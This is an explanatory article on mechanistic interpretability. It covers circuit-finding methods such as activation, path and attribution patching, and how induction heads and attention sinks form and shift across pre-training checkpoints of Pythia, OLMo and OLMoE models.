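# How pre-training reorganises information flow in transformer circuits

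## Circuits, checkpoints and the measurement of importance

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that might come next. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights over billions or trillions of tokens so that the scores better match the actual next token. The network's main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately.

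Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have traced particular skills to sets of attention heads and MLP layers called circuits. Most of them studied fully trained models. A smaller group has followed circuits through training, using saved copies of the weights called checkpoints, and has found that circuits can keep changing long after the model has the skill. These researchers ask what changes in the circuits and whether information comes to depend on a few critical components.

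### The residual stream

At each token position the network carries a running vector, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token itself. Each layer then reads the stream through a linear projection, computes a result and adds it back. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every component so far. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs are also added together, so each head counts as a separate component even though ordinary code computes them in one large matrix multiplication.

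Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote without the layers between them passing it on. The information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it by writing its negative. Every component therefore has a possible connection to every component in a later layer. Since the layers run in a fixed order, nothing a component writes can return to it within the same pass, so the model is a directed acyclic graph with components as nodes and arrows running from writer to reader.

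The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. There are so many because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies from there. An edge means only that information could pass along it, and whether anything important does depends on the text.

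### A circuit for two names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small gets this right, which it does in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. They measured the skill by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and traced the skill to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, in later layers, use that signal to steer the last heads in the chain, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

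That set of heads, with the connections between them, is a circuit, which is a small subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. A circuit is always defined relative to a task, and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small have other functions but contribute little to picking the right name.

To study a circuit, researchers also need a corrupted version of each sentence for comparison. Here, it is the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which changes the right answer to "John". Grammar, length and setting stay the same, so any difference between the two runs has to do with the names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this comparison reveals only components that respond to the difference. It doesn't reveal a head that registers "a person's name comes next", because that head does the same thing on both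 sentences.

### Models with public checkpoints

Following a circuit through training requires weights saved along the way, which few developers publish. The most widely used set is Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 154 checkpoints per model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes the schedule: one checkpoint before training, one each after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run covers 300 billion. This schedule leaves an awkward gap of about a billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000.

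OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a second model family with public checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues left it out because some checkpoints were missing when they wrote their paper. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses checkpoints from a later one-billion-parameter version, OLMo-2-1B. OLMoE, from the same institute, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs instead of a single MLP, and a learned router sends each token through a few of them.

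The evidence on circuits during pre-training comes almost entirely from fairly small models, with between 14 million and about 7 billion parameters, partly because of cost. Tigges and colleagues tested the skills of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters but searched for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion. Applying the findings to the far larger commercial models of 2026 requires extrapolation.

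### Removing and swapping activations

The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. However, later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, in which case zeroing it causes damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. They averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name was present at that position but removed which name it was. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another real input, such as the corrupted twin.

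The choice of ablation method can change how important the same head appears. Suppose a head's output, along the one direction that matters, is 5 on the original sentence, 4 on average and 3 on the twin sentence. Zero ablation reduces the output by 5, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2.

Activation patching is the general procedure behind resample ablation. The researcher runs the model on one sentence and stores the activations (the components' outputs on that input), then runs it on the other sentence and replaces one activation with its stored value. The shift in the logit difference is that component's causal effect. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient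 to restore the behaviour.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. If a component C needs the right input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it, because B is still wrong. If the right input from either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes C, but corrupting A alone does no visible harm, because B still supplies the right input.

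Real models contain this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because a set of backup heads took over the copying. A low ablation score can therefore mean either that a component is irrelevant or that other components compensate when it is removed, and anyone who claims that a model depends on a few components has to establish which.

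Patching a head also changes the input of everything downstream of it, which hides the route by which its effect travels. Path patching isolates the route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x occurs four times in this expression, once for each route through the network: straight through, through f₀ only, through f₁ only, and through f₀ and then f₁. If we treat each occurrence as a separate copy, and feed the corrupted sentence into one copy and the original into the other three, the change in the output is due to that route alone. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the output, looking first for heads that act directly on the scores, then for heads that act on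 the queries of those heads, and so on.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a fresh run of the network for every edge. For a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, at 154 checkpoints, that comes to about five million runs for each pair of sentences. Studies of training therefore tend to use a shortcut from calculus, attribution patching. The backward pass, the same computation that supplies the gradients in training, yields the rate at which the metric M changes with each activation. Multiply that rate by the amount by which the activation differs between the two sentences:

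estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original sentence and a′ is the activation on the twin. If the activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. Real activations are vectors, so we multiply the change by the gradient for each coordinate and add the results.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This scores every edge in the graph with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how to score a component by summing the absolute scores of all the edges that touch it.

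The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the starting point. If the slope in the example shrinks steadily from 0.3 to 0.1 along the way, real patching gives 0.4, so the estimate of 0.6 is 50% too high. If the slope is zero at the start, the estimate is zero, however large the true effect. This happens in attention because a head's attention weights barely change once one position takes nearly all of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify this saturation as one common reason why the method misses important components. Another is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers are nearly equal and opposite, so a small error in either can be larger than their sum. They advise checking the highest-scoring components with real patching, which removes false positives but cannot recover a component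 that the estimate ranked near the bottom.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is the repair that most of the training studies adopted. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the two sentences instead of taking it at one end. The score of an edge from u to v is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ

where z′ᵤ and zᵤ are the sender's outputs on the twin and on the original, L is the loss (the metric with its sign reversed), and step k takes the gradient at the receiver's input on a blend of the two sentences' embeddings, k/m original and the rest twin. They use five steps. In the example with the shrinking slope, the average is about 0.2 and the estimate comes out near the true 0.4.

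EAP-IG is often much better than the plain method at finding circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the plain method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left after Hanna and colleagues pruned the dead ends. The plain method had not highly ranked the edge from the embeddings into the first MLP layer, which almost everything else needs, whereas EAP-IG had. But EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of individual edges more accurately. Its advantage was in the few dozen edges at the top of the ranking.

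The remaining errors are large enough to matter. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching in Pythia-410M, using the five components with the largest true effects. The average error, as a share of the whole range of true effects, was 22 per cent on the two-name task, 36 per cent on a task about comparing years and 69 per cent on factual recall. Integrated gradients, applied head by head, reduced these errors to 17, 25 and 64 per cent. In GPT-2 small, a head that ranked 7th by real patching ranked 27th by attribution, which put its effect at less than a quarter of the true value. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the non-linear response of the downstream layers. Attribution scores for factual recall therefore deserve much less trust than scores for the two-name task. Comparisons between checkpoints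 could also be misleading, because a head's attention may sharpen during training and lower its attribution ranking even if its real effect stays the same.

### Faithfulness, necessity and sufficiency

To turn a ranking of edges into a circuit, researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and test whether they can do the task without the others. They run the model on the original sentence but give every edge outside the circuit its activations from the corrupted sentence. If the model still scores "Mary" above "John" by about the usual margin, the circuit is faithful.

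Hanna and colleagues normalise a circuit's score, m, to give its faithfulness, (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole model's score on the original and b′ is its score on the twin. If the model's logit difference is 4 on the original and −4 on the twin, and the circuit's is 2.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches 80 per cent of the model's performance, considering only circuits with at most 5 per cent of the model's edges. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified reached 87 per cent under mean ablation.

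These percentages are hard to compare across studies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that any such test involves, including what counts as a component, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and what to replace the ablated activations with. No two of the published studies they compare make the same six choices.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit alone is sufficient for a behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, one ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks whether the skill disappears. If a model has two duplicate circuits, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Wang and colleagues found something close to this, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as their full one. A high faithfulness score is therefore not enough to identify one circuit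 as the right one. If a search picked one duplicate at one checkpoint and the other at the next, the results would suggest turnover, the replacement of components while the skill stays, even if neither circuit had changed.

### Comparing two circuits

Jaccard similarity is the usual measure of overlap between two circuits. It is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one checkpoint's circuit is {A, B, C, D} and the next one's is {C, D, E}, they share two components out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. The score also depends on the circuits' sizes. A circuit of 10 components contained in a circuit of 40 scores only 0.25, so when a circuit grows between checkpoints, the low score can make it look as if its components were replaced.

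A similarity score between two circuits means little without a baseline. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small and found that even unrelated ones had a node similarity of about 0.25, but often an edge similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15. They could infer little about function from moderate overlap. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node similarity of 0.58, yet the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

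The scoring method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average similarity of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Similarities between checkpoints are therefore meaningful only if the same method was used throughout, and even then they partly reflect the method.

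### Three meanings of concentration

Researchers use "concentration" and similar words for several properties that do not always occur together. One is causal concentration, in which a few components account for most of the effect on a task. If five components account for 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the total effect, the top two account for 80 per cent. If each accounted for 20 per cent, it would take four to reach 80 per cent. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) summarise such a list as a single number, the entropy of the scores, which falls as a few edges take a larger share. Both measures assume that effects add up, but backup heads violate that assumption. Two components that can compensate for each other may each score near zero even though the task depends entirely on the pair.

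Most of the graph's connections can also be concentrated in a few nodes, called hubs. Graph theory has several centrality measures for finding them. A hub may still matter little for a given task if its connections are weak or carry information unrelated to the task. A name mover head can matter a lot even if it has only one strong connection to the output.

In many models, a large share of the attention heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Such a token is called an attention sink. The attention is concentrated on one position but can come from hundreds of heads, so a strong sink is not evidence that the model depends on a few heads or that any of them is a hub.

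## Induction heads and attention sinks in three one-billion-parameter models

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Transformers form these heads early in pre-training. Checkpoints from three models of about one billion parameters suggest that some of the heads don't stay in place afterwards, contrary to the usual account. More than half of all attention heads in these models come to attend mostly to the first token of the text.

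### How two heads continue a repeated phrase

In the text "Anna Weber met Tom. Anna", the likely next token is "Weber". If each word and the full stop is one token, the second "Anna" is at position 6. The induction circuit predicts "Weber" using two heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it copies information about "Anna" into the residual stream, which then represents both "Weber" and the preceding "Anna". In the later layer, the induction head forms a query from "Anna" at position 6 and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. Those keys include what the previous-token head wrote, so position 2 matches best and the head attends there. The value vector from position 2 carries information about "Weber" to position 6, which raises the score of "Weber" as the next token.

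This takes at least two layers, because without the earlier head the key at position 2 would depend only on "Weber". The specific names don't matter, so researchers usually test for induction heads with random tokens, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a second route, observed in GPT-2. The earlier head, working at position 6, attends back to the first "Anna" and copies that token's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to "Weber". This works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

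### The loss bump

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts late in a text than early on, and measured it by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

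Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss curve flattened steadily except for a visible bump in that window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

That timing is only correlational evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, since something else could have changed at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one:

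k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a trainable number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change lets a single layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments that removed heads one at a time from small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, and the paper rates this evidence as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, it considers the ablations only suggestive that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It reports no ablations for the full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

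Even a clean ablation shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation produced the ability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Grafting experiments come closer to showing that. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), models that started from an English-trained donor's weights gained and lost their early advantage in step with induction heads.

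Later work supports the early timing. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that induction heads form in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M between 1 and 4 billion tokens into training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still treated it as an open question why they form at that point and what in the training text prompts it.

Olsson and colleagues were more confident in their explanation of in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training, because a lot could change inside a model while its in-context learning score stayed constant. Tracking individual heads after the transition can show whether such changes occurred.

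### Screening every head at every checkpoint

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, traced induction heads and attention sinks through pre-training in Pythia 1B, which has 128 attention heads, and in OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which have 256 each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu planned ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and ended up with eight to ten. They run from 2 million to 300 billion tokens for Pythia, from 2 billion to 3 trillion for OLMo, and from 20 billion to 5.1 trillion for OLMoE, which already had induction heads at its first checkpoint.

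The test material is 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains filler, a random pair A B, more filler and then A again. For each head, Xu measures how much attention it pays from the final A to the B, and compares this with an even spread of attention:

selectivity = (attention to the target) ÷ (1/(T − k))

T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, a head that gives B 20 per cent of its attention scores 0.2 × 255 = 51, just above the 50 that Xu requires for the induction circuit. The same calculation with other targets identifies previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads (which attend to the earlier A itself), first-token heads and two further types. A head belongs to the type on which it scores highest, provided that score is at least 30.

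Under this formula no head could score above 255, yet Xu reports 585 for one first-token head. The denominator was presumably the head's measured average attention to the other positions. If so, a score of 50 requires only about 16 per cent of the head's attention, and a head can qualify while most of its attention goes elsewhere.

The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia-410M. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the companion paper on methods, removing all 11 heads that scored at least 50 in that model reduced accuracy on the test sequences to zero. Xu then checked the threshold in the three larger models. In Pythia 1B, three heads meet the threshold, and removing them eliminates 94 per cent of the accuracy. Eliminating all of it requires removing the 11 heads that score at least 10. In OLMo, two heads with scores above 100 account for almost the whole effect, and in OLMoE, four heads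 account for all of it.

So nearly all of the measured skill depends on a handful of heads, which is strong causal concentration. The evidence is weaker for OLMoE, because removing four random heads cut accuracy from 4.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent, while removing its four induction heads from the same layers cut it to zero.

### A head that changed before it specialised

Xu also tracks how varied each head's outputs are, using a quantity called the participation ratio. The head's outputs at the final A, one for each of the 2,000 sequences, form the rows of a matrix. The singular values σᵢ of that matrix measure how strong the outputs are along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu converts them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

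pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The ratio is 1 if every output lies along one direction and 4 if four directions have equal shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8. (Elsewhere the name usually refers to 1/Σpᵢ², which would give 2.7 here.) The ratio is near 1 for a head that writes much the same thing whatever the text contains, and high for a head whose output varies with the tokens it reads.

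The clearest example is L4H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero) in Pythia 1B, which is the model's most selective induction head by the end of training.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

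At half a billion tokens, the head's outputs already varied along many directions, but it gave B less attention than B would get from an even spread. The head had passed the threshold of 50 by 6.3 billion tokens. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, but no measurements were taken between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. The head could have crossed the threshold soon after 1.07 billion, so the lead might be only about twofold.

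It may indeed have been shorter. In a separate check on background noise, Xu examined Pythia 1B at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and found a head with an induction selectivity of 125. At least one induction head had therefore formed well before 6 billion tokens, which fits the window in the smaller Pythia models. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found Pythia's public checkpoints too sparse between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow induction heads as they formed, so it trained a small model with frequent checkpoints instead.

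Xu found a raised participation ratio at or before the threshold crossing in all ten of the final induction heads sampled. But a raised ratio doesn't predict which heads will do induction, because the ratio also rises in heads that become previous-token heads or sinks, and some layer-0 heads in Pythia start training with a ratio of about 60 because their attention is random. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* examined the spectra of Pythia's attention weights and couldn't reliably identify the future previous-token head before it formed.

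### Heads that join and heads that drop out

At the end of training, Xu's induction circuits contain three heads in Pythia, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE. The screen detects two-thirds of these heads within the first 2 per cent of training, after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE.

But the early circuits also contain heads that don't last. Xu compared all the heads that passed the screen at formation with all those that passed at the end, and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

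Pythia and OLMo both score 0.33, but Pythia's circuit lost and gained heads while OLMo's only gained them. Xu's counts for Pythia fit a circuit that began with five heads, lost three and gained one, leaving two shared heads out of six. In OLMo, the circuit began with one head and gained two, leaving one shared head out of three. OLMoE's counts fit a circuit that began with five heads, lost three and gained two, leaving two shared heads out of seven.

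The similarities also depend on the threshold. Pythia's head L5H7 scored 164 at formation and ended close to 50, and counting it as a survivor would raise Pythia's similarity to 0.5. Across thresholds from 30 to 100, Xu's similarities range from 0.2 to 0.5.

Still, some of the changes are much too large to be threshold effects. The two strongest induction heads in OLMoE's first checkpoint fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head, L9H8, rose from 25 to 165.

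Turnover isn't constant, either. In the methods paper, Xu took a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model that had finished training on one collection of web text and trained it further on another. The same five induction heads passed the screen before and after. But the further training covered only about half a billion tokens, and the two collections were similar, so the result is weak evidence about what happens over trillions of tokens.

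Each of the three large models comes from a single training run. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, and each run used a different set of heads to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. A second run of Pythia or OLMoE would probably lose and gain different heads.

### What the departed heads were still doing

A head can stop showing the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested for this by zeroing groups of heads together (group ablation) and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing random heads in the same layers.

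The three Pythia heads that stopped being induction heads had all become attention sinks. Removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training raised it by 0.3 points, no different from removing random heads. At least by this test, they no longer contributed to induction.

The OLMoE heads that had left the induction role still contributed to performance. Removing them as a group reduced performance by 10.3 points at formation and 4.0 at the end. One of them, L10H2, had become a sink, and removing it alone reduced performance by only 0.3 points. Another, L6H1, had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it alone reduced performance by 3.1 points, 5.5 standard deviations worse than removing a random head. Xu concludes that a head's remaining contribution depends on the role it moves into, not on whether the model is a mixture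 of experts. The comparison within OLMoE supports this, but only one sink head and one duplicate-token head were tested individually.

Xu argues that finding the earlier copy of a token is a step in induction, so L6H1 changed roles within the circuit. Another OLMoE head, L3H15, makes this more plausible. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never scored above 1 for induction. Removing it still caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for a random head, so the screen clearly misses heads that matter.

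How these heads help is less clear. In the standard induction circuit, the earlier head attends to the previous token, not to an earlier copy of the current one. GPT-2 has a second route that uses duplicate-token heads, but it requires position information in the residual stream. OLMoE's Llama-style design applies position inside the attention calculation instead. Path patching from L3H15 to the induction heads could show what they receive from it.

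If removing three heads lowered accuracy by 10 points at formation, accuracy must have been above 10 per cent at that time. By the end, it was 4.05 per cent in Pythia and 4.8 per cent in OLMoE. The induction ability on this test therefore shrank by more than half while the heads behind it changed, although Xu describes the ability as stable. Perhaps the models came to treat strings of random tokens differently as they learned more about real text.

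Low accuracy also makes the ablations noisy. With 2,000 sequences, 4 per cent is about 80 correct answers, and a change of 0.3 percentage points is about six answers. Accuracy varied especially widely in Pythia 1B, from 0.65 to 36 per cent across nine runs in which Xu removed 11 random heads. The result for Pythia's departed heads is therefore weaker evidence than the OLMoE results.

It also isn't certain that the same heads handle repetition in ordinary text. They seem to in the final OLMoE model, where removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens in web text 7.5 times as much as removing random heads. But Xu didn't repeat that test at earlier checkpoints, so the evidence for turnover comes entirely from artificial sequences.

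### The growth of attention sinks

The share of first-token heads grew in all three models, while the induction circuits stayed small. In OLMo, Xu found no first-token heads at 52 billion tokens. They made up 7.4 per cent of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70.3 per cent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint sampled, and eventually levelled off at 80.9 per cent. In Pythia, the share rose from 10.9 per cent at 6 billion tokens to 46.1 per cent at 80 billion and 57.8 per cent at the end of training. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42.2 per cent at 104 billion and 75.8 per cent at the end.

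The rise in OLMo started late, but its average rate per token was about the same as in the other two models. OLMo rose by 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens, compared with 0.46 in OLMoE between 20 and 104 billion tokens and 0.48 in Pythia between 6 and 80 billion. Xu calls OLMo's rise a sharp transition and the other two gradual, which is how they look on a logarithmic time axis. OLMo may have risen faster at some point in the unobserved gap between checkpoints, but these checkpoints can't show whether it did.

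Xu also argues that induction heads and sinks arise in separate transitions, with sinks taking 10 to 20 times as many tokens to appear in OLMo and OLMoE. This ratio compares the first few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks, a much more demanding milestone. If the threshold for sinks is 10 per cent of heads instead, OLMoE reaches it by 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count of its first available checkpoint. The evidence for two transitions is stronger in OLMo, which had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and no sinks at 52 billion.

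Between formation and the end of training, no sink head fell back below the stricter threshold of 50. The number of heads above it rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

No model had sinks in layer 0 or 1 at any checkpoint. Xu attributes this to the architecture, arguing that a sink is of no use until earlier layers have mixed information between positions. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, where attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, together with the length of that token's residual vector. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception in Gemma 7B, where a head in the first layer attends to the first token unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

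The reason sinks formed so late in OLMo is unclear. Pythia and OLMo differ in training data, but also in architecture and length of training. OLMo and OLMoE are supposed to share a dataset, DCLM, which would leave the mixture-of-experts design as the main difference. However, the methods paper describes OLMo's data only as "DCLM-aligned".

Training settings could also be responsible. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters and saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (1 to 2 billion tokens). Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sinks. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), first-token attention rose sharply in the middle and late layers of a retrained Pythia-410M, but adding a gate to each head's output kept it much lower throughout training.

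### Why models form sinks

The most common explanation for attention sinks is based on softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into attention weights. The weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If it attends to a token whose value vector is nearly zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

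Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much smaller than those of other tokens. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, whose weights needn't add up to one, attention sinks didn't appear in models with up to a billion parameters. Adding a trainable sink to absorb surplus attention is less effective. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), such a sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main target in others.

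A feedback loop could explain how attention sinks form during training. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied a small transformer on an artificial task in which it has to copy a token after certain trigger tokens and use simple word-pair statistics everywhere else. Its attention head is useful only at the triggers. At other positions, attention to the first token pushes that token's value towards zero. The smaller value adds less to the head's output, which in turn favours more attention to the first token. In checkpoints of OLMo-7B, they also observed attention to the first token increasing as its value shrank.

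*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that, across 13 Pythia checkpoints, the attention pattern in 202 of 213 such sink heads formed before or at the same time as a fall in the head's capacity to amplify signals.

Barbero and colleagues examine how the whole network benefits when heads attend to the first token. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to the first token do less mixing. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

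This explanation predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 405 billion. In 120-million-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common when the texts were longer.

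A head could prevent excessive mixing without a sink by attending to its own position. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, calculate that sinks usually need smaller weights than this alternative, and training favours smaller weights. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a head outputs zero at some positions if and only if it uses a sink there. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a variant of the copying task, though Súkeník and colleagues consider one of its assumptions about token positions too strong.

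The softmax and mixing explanations complement each other. Softmax makes it hard for a head to do nothing, an attention sink lets it, and a deep network benefits when many heads do nothing most of the time.

### Whether a first-token head is idle

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so strong attention to the first token doesn't guarantee a small output. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a first token with a value vector of length 0.1, and 10 per cent to another token with a value vector of length 10, the first adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the second adds one of length 1.

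Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this in 14 models. For each of 12 measures, they zeroed the heads that seemed inactive and checked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.6 per cent of heads before accuracy fell by more than one per cent. With measures that also took account of values and outputs, they could remove 12.2 per cent. The most reliable of these was the size of a head's output relative to others in its layer. The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 family. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, they could remove only 0.4 per cent of heads using first-token attention, compared with 8.3 per cent using output size.

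Many first-token heads are idle only on some inputs. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is idle on Wikipedia text and active on code. The Gemma head that responds to apostrophes switches between idle and active within a sentence. Its value vector for the first token is the smallest, so it writes little until an apostrophe appears.

The first token can be essential even where individual sink heads are not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction by proposing to prune sink heads but keep the token. In one experiment by Barbero and colleagues, every text used to train the model began with the same special token. Leaving that token out at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

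Xu's counts of sink heads can therefore include heads that the model uses. In Pythia-410M, L11H14 scores 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so the screen classifies it as a sink, but removing it halves the model's induction accuracy.

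## Transplanting an induction circuit into an untrained model

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) measured how much an early circuit helps the rest of training, which an ablation can't show. In *What Survives the Reset*, they copied an induction circuit into a network with random weights and then trained that network on English. The copied circuit provided most of the head start that a full earlier round of training gives, and a circuit they wrote by hand provided all of it.

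### Two stages and a reset

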